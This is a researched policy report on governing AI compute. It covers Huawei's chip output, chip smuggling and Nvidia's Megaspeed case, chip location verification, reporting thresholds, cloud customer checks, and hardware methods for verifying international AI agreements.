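Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at most. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is much weaker. Its best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

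High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. China makes little of it, and Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled before the controls tightened or obtained despite them. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to use only Chinese memory, its compute output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied to Huawei in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

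Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version with slower memory, designed for processing users' prompts when a model runs. These chips are less suitable for training than their rated speed implies, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Even so, 880,000 H100-equivalents in one year is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. It is also about 29 times the number needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three months.

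**Legal imports** could also grow quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so those chips alone would nearly match Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had recently obtained about 10,000 H200s each. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take just under ten months on 10,000 of them.

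**National shares.** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

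These shares describe where the chips are, but a developer in one country can rent chips in another. Chinese companies would have access to about an eighth of the world's compute by ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented capacity.

### Have the controls held back Chinese models?

Chinese developers still train strong models. Most estimates for 2026 place the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, four to eight months behind the best closed models. Analysts disagree about how much of that gap is due to the controls.

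The argument that the controls widened the gap starts with Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia. CNAS looked at 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was known. Only two had used Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

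Using Huawei chips seems to have delayed at least one developer, DeepSeek, in training its next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The limits on chipmaking equipment and memory explain much of Huawei's low output. McGuire argues in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that the United States should keep its controls because Huawei's weakness leaves China with no domestic substitute that can catch up with Nvidia.

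Those who think the controls did little can point to the models' capabilities. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 about six months later with less than one eightieth of the training compute, so a large compute disadvantage did not produce a similarly large capability gap. AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the controls were in force. Developers found other supplies of compute and learned to use what they had more efficiently.

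In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthens them (quoted in Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei did overtake Nvidia as China's main source of compute, at least by rated speed, after official exports of Nvidia's H20 paused. But Huawei's shortage of memory limits how much it can gain from that.

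Separating the two cases requires knowing what Chinese developers would have done without the controls. National shares of compute cannot show this, because Chinese companies also have less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in a free market. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong complicate the comparison further, because Beijing itself has kept them out.

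The gap between Chinese and leading models is also hard to interpret. Because followers can copy much of a leader's work, Chinese developers might stay only a few months behind even if the controls were working as intended. If developers in other countries that can buy chips freely do no better than the Chinese companies, a lack of chips is probably not the main reason for the gap.

Changes in the rules provide a better test. The November 2026 rule restricts what may have been Chinese developers' largest source of compute, without directly changing their talent or access to published research. If their releases fall further behind over the next year or two while followers elsewhere keep pace, that would be good evidence that compute matters. The DeepSeek delay already suggests this, but it concerns only one company and one model.

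There is fairly strong evidence so far that the controls have made training more expensive and awkward for Chinese developers, but weak evidence that they have kept the best Chinese models much further behind than they would otherwise be.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers that contained them. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the problem. His testimony confirms that smuggling happens but does not narrow Epoch AI's range.

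Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The diversion model's figure of 111,000 H100-equivalents comes from the difference of 50,000 chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

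Huang said he first learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, at least five months after Huang heard about the investigation.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he did not believe at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. That defence depends on what Nvidia knew. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator wants to see the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, which could show what officials had told the company. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports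 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the committee on 17 December.

Even if Nvidia acted in good faith throughout, the case shows how slowly ordinary checks can work. Nvidia often sells to companies that build servers, and a chip may change hands several times before it reaches a data centre. By the time anyone counts the chips there, any missing ones may have been gone for months.

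Huang told the committee that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia also plans to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

### Finding a chip by timing a signal

Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. For AI chips, researchers have paid more attention to timing signals over a network than to satellite positioning. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The reply has to carry proof that it came from that chip, such as a signature made with a secret key inside the chip.

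Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The measured time covers the journey in both directions, so:

maximum distance = ½ × delay × signal speed

If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away:

½ × 0.01 s × 200,000 km/s = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. A fast reply is much stronger evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can cross a fibre faster than physics allows.

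This makes the method good at showing that a chip is not in China, if there is a server close to where the chip should be. Suppose a chip in Singapore answers a server there within 10 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, too far for a reply to arrive in that time. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. The method therefore needs a denser network of servers, and better connections, in places close to China.

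### Comparing the ways to track chips

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared tracking methods in an October 2026 study. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained that they had reviewed five categories:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the data centre
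- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes signal timing, satellite positioning and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to

The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

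To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This result depends on the range of costs and smuggling patterns they chose to simulate. Nobody has yet tracked exported chips on this scale and compared the results with the model.

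Feldgoise says that signal timing still has serious limitations and that physical inspections are a useful supplement, particularly for following up a suspicious result. The timing check produces only a lead, and somebody still has to find out where the chip went. He expects tracking to make smuggling more expensive and deter some of it, but says it is impossible to know how much.

Staffing could be another constraint, because more leads will not achieve much if BIS lacks the people to pursue them. In 2025, CNAS put BIS's total budget at $191 million and described the agency as under-resourced. It estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double what BIS spent each year on enforcing export controls.

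Tracking also misses most of the compute in ChinaTalk's table. A chip in Malaysia would pass the test even if its user were in Beijing, because timing its replies only locates the chip. The method doesn't cover Huawei's chips, and other devices would be needed to show what a chip is computing. Tracking would mainly protect future shipments of American chips from diversion.

### The Chip Security Act

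The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Negotiators are considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defence bill's final text was due in December, so the act was not yet law at the start of that month.

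Industry has opposed the bill partly on technical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

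Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits with what Nvidia has done since. Nvidia will find it hard to argue that tracking is impossible if it can offer tracking to its customers. It could still reasonably object to the cost, or to a design that gave attackers a new way into its chips.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose signal timing or accept periodic audits at the customer's site.

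In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects to both the bill's deadline and its audits. Inspections work much better when they are random or come at very short notice, because a data centre that knows the date can prepare. The bill's wording requires neither. Rehman also thinks a year is too long when AI is advancing so quickly, and notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines. The year is a maximum, though, so the department could move faster.

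The choice of mechanism will matter as much as whether the act passes. Signal timing could flag a missing chip within days if the server contacted it often enough, while an annual audit might not catch it for most of a year. In either case, the requirement would apply only to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, so it would do almost nothing about the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that are probably already in China.

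## What can reporting thresholds and cloud customer checks detect?

Reporting thresholds reveal large training runs by developers who obey the law. Cloud companies could detect some unreported runs, because they know who is renting thousands of chips and for how long. But American proposals to make them check or report their customers have progressed slowly. Both kinds of rule do little to detect an attacker who owns the chips or needs only a few of them.

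### Who must report, and what

A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must make disclosures or take safety measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first one in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the thresholds now in force come from the European Union and individual American states.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the federal, European and Californian rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) cover the two newest state laws.

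| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP if mainly on biological sequence data | Report the run to the government and disclose security and risk-management practices | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model's safety, including by trying to make it misbehave | In force |
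| California SB 53 | Developers training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

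The executive order required developers to report training runs to the government. The state laws focus on how companies manage risk and what they do after an incident, so officials might not learn of a dangerous model until something has gone wrong.

New York's revenue limit keeps the burden off small companies. It also leaves out the kind of developer that worries security officials most, a group that trains a model only for its own use and might have no revenue.

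There is also no agreed standard for which operations count towards a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run. The EU AI Act also counts everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Post-training now takes far more compute than it did a few years ago, so the same model can be above the threshold under one method of counting and below it under another.

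Modified models raise a similar problem. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that amount, it would have remained a derivative of the original, and removing today's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

### Finding a run that nobody reported

Reporting requirements reveal only the training runs that developers choose to report. Someone training a model to attack others has no reason to report it, and the fines are too small to change that. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million, about 0.5% of the $207 million it would cost to rent the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

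A duty to report training runs helps expose a hidden attacker when someone else can see the run. Suppose a cloud company notices that a customer has kept 30,000 H100s busy for three months. Officials would have no particular reason to ask about this if developers had no duty to report. With the duty in place, they can check whether any developer has declared the run. If none has, they have grounds for an inquiry, even though nobody outside knows what the model can do or what it is for. Tax authorities similarly compare a person's tax return with what employers and banks have told them.

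This kind of comparison is practical while there are few large runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. A small office could look into each one. By 2030, the forecast rises to 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The forecast covers only publicly known models, so any secret runs would be additional.

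Employees can also reveal a training run, since a large one needs a team. California's whistleblower protections make it safer for team members to speak up, but they would do little to protect someone working for a foreign intelligence service.

### What a cloud company knows

A company that rents out chips is well placed to notice a large training run on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving these compute providers formal duties, much as governments already require banks to watch for money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities.

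A provider has billing details for each customer and knows how many chips the customer has reserved, of what type and for how long. These records are enough to work out the most compute a customer could have used:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed of each chip

For 30,000 H100s over 90 days, this gives:

30,000 × 2,160 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The true figure depends on utilisation. At 40 per cent it would be a little over 9 × 10²⁵, just under the Californian threshold. Many providers could narrow the range with measurements they already take to keep their equipment running, such as power use and the traffic between servers.

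The same measurements give clues to the type of work. During training, chips exchange a lot of data with one another but usually very little with the outside world, whereas a model that serves customers constantly sends and receives internet traffic. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to recognise frontier training from these measurements without reading anything confidential.

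A cloud provider normally cannot see a customer's code or data. It could tell that a customer was training a very large model, but not whether the training text was medical journals or instructions for making weapons, or whether the developer had run a required safety test. With more research, "confidential computing" might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. An attacker would not want to prove them, but a refusal would at least give the provider a reason to be suspicious.

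Heim and colleagues set out four roles for providers, including securer and record keeper. As securers, providers would protect customers' models and algorithms from theft. As record keepers, they would store information about who used how much compute and hand it over when the law required it, which would help investigators trace a harmful model back to the people who trained it.

As verifiers, providers would check what customers told them. If a developer said it had trained several small models, all below the threshold, the provider could see whether the pattern of use fitted that account. Before releasing a very large block of chips, the provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

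Providers could also enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off customers who break them. A training run takes weeks or months, so a provider that becomes suspicious partway through can still stop it.

Many leading AI developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues want the scheme to cover a company's internal use of compute as well, but the company would then be checking up on itself, or on a partner whose success it profits from. Customers may also object to the loss of privacy, and foreign governments may not want American companies monitoring their projects. If only some countries took part, developers could move their training to one that didn't.

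### Customer checks in American law

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers much as banks do. According to a summary by the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to keep a written programme for verifying identities, and to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict access to American cloud services for particular foreign persons or whole jurisdictions.

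AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, two months after the executive order that had called for it was revoked. Even if finalized, the rule would have covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also identify domestic customers who use frontier-scale compute. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the checks by renting through an American company.

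The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) is aimed at people who get around export controls by renting computing power. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it would let officials apply existing controls to the remote use of American technology if they determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. In August, the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* listed it as being in the Senate Banking Committee. BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres has since achieved part of the same aim.

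A third proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers tell the government when they suspect a customer linked to a US adversary of misusing their chips. Such reports are legally risky now because the law generally forbids companies to disclose customers' content or records to the government, according to Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill, which Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would leave reporting voluntary. Moolenaar said it would require providers to verify their users' identities, but the announcement describes no such requirement.

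That rule does require a customer check. BIS expects chip exporters and overseas data centres to find out whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This could expose a Chinese company using a Malaysian front company, but it would not detect a dangerous training project run by a customer with no such owner or controller.

None of these measures would require a cloud company to tell the government about a large run by an American customer. The state laws do not require it either, because they put the duty on the developer. A developer that ignored those laws could go unnoticed even if its cloud company had a complete record of the chips the developer used.

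### Can providers detect a run split into pieces?

A developer might try to stay under a threshold by dividing one large run into several smaller jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer so that each part is too small to report. The paper considers jobs run in sequence, jobs run in parallel, and training disguised as another kind of computing.

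Their method has two stages. First, the provider marks any job that could be training, judging by its total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. If the legal threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest marking jobs from 10²⁴ FLOP upwards, to catch pieces of a training run as small as one hundredth of the threshold. Second, the provider adds up a customer's marked jobs, including those that run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data. If their combined compute exceeds the threshold, or their combined speed is high enough to reach it within a few years, the customer faces an inspection.

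The reasoning behind this is simple. Splitting a run changes how the jobs look individually, but it doesn't reduce the compute they need in total. A disguise can only add activity to that total. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible as long as five assumptions hold:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- They can record the necessary measurements without reading customers' code or data.
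- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

Providers already collect most of the measurements. Sharing them is much harder, because a customer could use providers in several countries, and those countries would have to agree on what to share and with whom. The method also adds up jobs by customer, so it depends on accurate identity checks. If a provider cannot tell that two companies have the same owner, it has no reason to combine their jobs.

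The number of providers that would have to join the scheme depends on the size of the training run. Very few companies can supply 30,000 H100s to one customer, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 3,000 for three months, which many more companies could supply.

Seferis and Fist are not very worried about false alarms because they expect that few customers can afford frontier training. This may be too optimistic. To stop anyone from finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under three years, the provider would have to flag every customer using more than about 2,700 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Many companies now rent that many chips to run models for their own customers, and inspectors would have to clear all of them, perhaps repeatedly.

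The conclusion also comes from analysis alone, since Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real cloud workloads. They note that the public datasets of such workloads do not represent frontier training. Their work is best regarded as a good argument that splitting a run within ordinary cloud services would leave traces, but not yet as evidence of how often providers would notice them.

They say the method would fail if developers learn to train a frontier model in separate parts that hardly communicate. Rahman similarly finds that training spread over many small sites could exceed every existing threshold, at considerable extra cost.

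Rahman recommends a combination of countermeasures. Governments could keep a registry of AI chips that records who owns them and when they change hands. This would be especially useful because spreading out a training run takes more chips in total, which makes the registry harder to avoid. If the chips could also report their location in a verifiable way, the loss of reports from many chips at once would itself be a warning.

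Rahman also suggests that whether owners must register a cluster should depend on its memory as well as its computing speed. Other measures need no new technology: rewards and protection for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, forensic accounting and ordinary intelligence work.

### Developers who own their chips

Cloud checks can't reveal a training run on hardware the developer owns. Officials must then rely on what the developer tells them, on informants, or on what they can observe from outside. Rahman thinks satellite images and monitoring of the electricity grid will reveal any frontier-scale data centre, though they would not show whether its owner was training a model or running one for millions of users.

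Smaller sites are harder to notice. One reported smuggling order included 2,400 H100s, enough to train a model like Kimi K2.5. These chips would draw about 3 megawatts before cooling, which is ordinary for an industrial building.

The attackers best able to train a frontier model are also the least likely to rent computing power. A government with a secret programme would be unlikely to run it on a foreign company's cloud if it could use chips in its own building. Customer checks are therefore more useful for denying rented chips to attackers who have no other source than for finding everyone who is training a dangerous model.

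### Small and specialised models

A legal reporting threshold does not cover training runs that fall below it. The table shows what it would take to complete different runs in three months at 40 per cent utilisation, and which thresholds in force in December 2026 each run would cross.

| Training run | Approximate number of H100s | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 | EU and California |
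| Just over 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,000 | EU |
| Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,900 | None |
| Biological model, just over 10²³ FLOP | 30 | None |

Biological models learn patterns in sequences such as DNA or proteins, and scientists can use them to predict or design biological molecules. These models can raise concerns about weapons even when they are much smaller than language models, so Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for them 1,000 times lower than the one for other models. That threshold ended when the order was revoked, and the EU Act's threshold does not replace it because it covers general-purpose models.

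Restoring the lower threshold would make honest developers report again, but it would be very hard to enforce against anyone else. Thirty H100s are an ordinary order for a university laboratory or a start-up. A provider could calculate that a customer had used 10²³ FLOP, but it normally cannot see the training data, so it could not tell that they were DNA sequences. For these models, controlling dangerous data or the laboratory materials needed to act on a design would probably be more useful than counting FLOP.

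### Compute used after training

Thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none of them attaches any duty to this compute. The omission is serious because letting a model work longer on a problem can make up for a smaller training run. The comparison does not include the American state laws. Those laws require reports of serious incidents, which can happen after release, but only from the developers they cover.

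Cloud companies could in principle watch for suspicious use of finished models as well as suspicious training, but the practical problem is quite different. A training customer is usually a large organisation that reserves many chips for weeks, whereas a model in use may receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run does.

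Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models. Major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them commercially, which is encouraging for catching ordinary users who break the rules on a cooperative company's service. But Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, so they do not solve the problem of an attacker who has trained a model in secret.

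### Are compute thresholds a sensible test of risk?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker has criticised compute thresholds as shortsighted. According to Ansari, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Much of the risk depends on how people use a model after training, which a threshold does not measure.

For example, the EU Act's threshold would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, although the two are about equally capable and an attacker might find either useful. Particular abilities can also appear quite suddenly as models grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored, but either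 way it is hard to predict how much compute will make a model dangerous.

Supporters of thresholds accept that compute is a rough guide to risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, such as capability tests, and updating the threshold over time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler also defend thresholds as a first filter. A filter needs to give regulators a manageable number of models to examine, including most of the dangerous ones, but it doesn't need to rank models by risk.

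Keeping a threshold up to date is difficult because regulators have reasons both to raise it and to lower it. As developers train more large models, a higher threshold would spare regulators from having to examine hundreds of them. But algorithms keep improving, so a lower threshold is needed to catch the same capabilities. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years.

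Regulators could ease this conflict by requiring less of developers just above a low threshold, who might only have to report their name, the amount of compute and the location of the chips. Expensive duties such as independent audits could then depend on what the trained model can do.

Hooker's criticism is strong if the aim is to decide which known models deserve the strictest rules, because capability tests are a better basis for that decision. But compute is more useful for finding hidden attackers, because a cloud company can count the chips and hours used while a model is still in training, even when the developer hides the model from regulators so that they cannot test it.

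## What can restrain a state that already has the chips?

Export controls and customer checks restrain an attacker only if someone else supplies the chips. They do not bind the United States, which controls much of the supply chain. China still relies heavily on foreign chips, but Huawei's own output is more than enough for a frontier training run.

A state that already has the chips can train a large model even if other governments refuse to sell to it. Those governments can offer to limit their own training if the state limits its own, threaten to sabotage the project, or press for shared principles on how countries develop AI. A mutual limit has to be verifiable, because a state that kept its word while a rival cheated would fall behind.

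### What inspectors would have to check

Under most proposals, each state would declare its large clusters and what it uses them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that inspectors would then need to establish that the declared work is what the state says it is and complies with the rules, and that the declared data centres are doing nothing else. They would also need to establish that the state has no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to break the agreement.

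Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, external devices that intercept data passing between chips, and external sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. States could use these human sources with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government whose staff are loyal or frightened. The technical methods could provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that monitored states could get around them until there has been much more research.

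Verification shows only whether a state has followed the agreed rule. For example, states might agree that before widely releasing a frontier model, they will test how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. A government could pass every inspection under that rule and still use the model for its own cyberattacks. To prevent misuse by the state itself, the rule would have to limit what the state trains or how capable the resulting model may be.

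### Checking a training run from its traces

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the best-known method for checking declared training. Because a model's weights change throughout training, the method uses a copy made partway through as evidence of what the chip was doing.

A chip's built-in software would copy the weights in its memory at random moments, so that the owner could not swap in harmless weights just before each copy. In a large training run, each chip holds only a small part of the model. The owner would store the copy, and the chip would compute a hash, a short code that matches only those exact weights, and keep the hash where the owner cannot alter it.

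The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the model saved at intervals. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce the matching weights and a transcript showing how they were trained. Repeating the whole run would take too much compute, so inspectors would rerun only a few stretches between saved copies. If the transcript is genuine, each stretch should end very close to the next saved copy.

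This retraining would take place on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would report only whether the transcript passed and whether the run followed the rules, so the inspectors would never see the data or the weights.

Finally, governments would track every chip from the factory and keep a directory of owners. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory, read their logs and check for tampering. One chip with an incriminating hash or damaged logging equipment would be enough to expose a training run.

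If a fraction *q* of all chips carries such evidence, the chance that *s* randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, inspectors therefore need:

*s* ≈ 2.3 ÷ *q*

Shavit gives an example with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed in 30 days would occupy about 1,300 of them, so *q*, the share of all chips used in the run, is about 0.00012. Inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

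The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's total computing capacity. Shavit assumed 10 million fast chips, equivalent to 30 million H100s, but Nvidia alone was expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. An agency watching for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore soon need more staff than Shavit estimated, although watching only for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a tenth of the staff.

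The method depends on several things that nobody has yet achieved. Above all, it must be very hard to invent a false transcript that leads to the recorded weights. Researchers have already fooled earlier methods of this type, and Shavit leaves a secure version to future work. There is also no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing something exempt, such as simulating the climate. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

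Shavit proposes a way to catch a state that reports one long run as several short ones. Every run would have to start from weights generated by a known random procedure. Inspectors could repeat the procedure and compare the weights, which would expose a run that secretly continued from an earlier one.

### Which hardware methods exist?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of chips by how close they are to being usable. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally the least developed. The table gives the state of the main methods, including results published since Ansari's April review.

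| Method | What it would do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Count chips and look for tampering | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Tell training from other work by power use or network traffic | Usable with cooperative owners; tested in experiments against disguised training |
| Comparison with recorded work | Raise an alarm when a chip's electrical signal differs from declared work | Tested on one chip |
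| Replay of training samples | Confirm that a transcript is genuine | Research methods exist, but none is secure enough |
| Licences enforced on the chip | Slow or stop a chip without current permission | Designed, but not built to withstand a state |
| FlexHEG | Prove facts about a chip's work while keeping the details secret | Designed, but not built |
| Joint approval of training runs | Require several states' consent before a run starts | Concept only |

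**Workload classification** has recognised AI training in ordinary computing centres with 95 per cent accuracy, but states might disguise their training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reviews two studies from 2026 in which classifiers were 97 or 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions. Against certain previously unseen disguises, one classifier's detection rate fell to 43 per cent. The other's fell to as low as 48 per cent, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

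Kimpson built a monitor from recordings of permitted work and had it flag everything else as suspicious. To make the recordings, Kimpson used a sensor clamped around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, which measured the current while the chip answered prompts or sat idle. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

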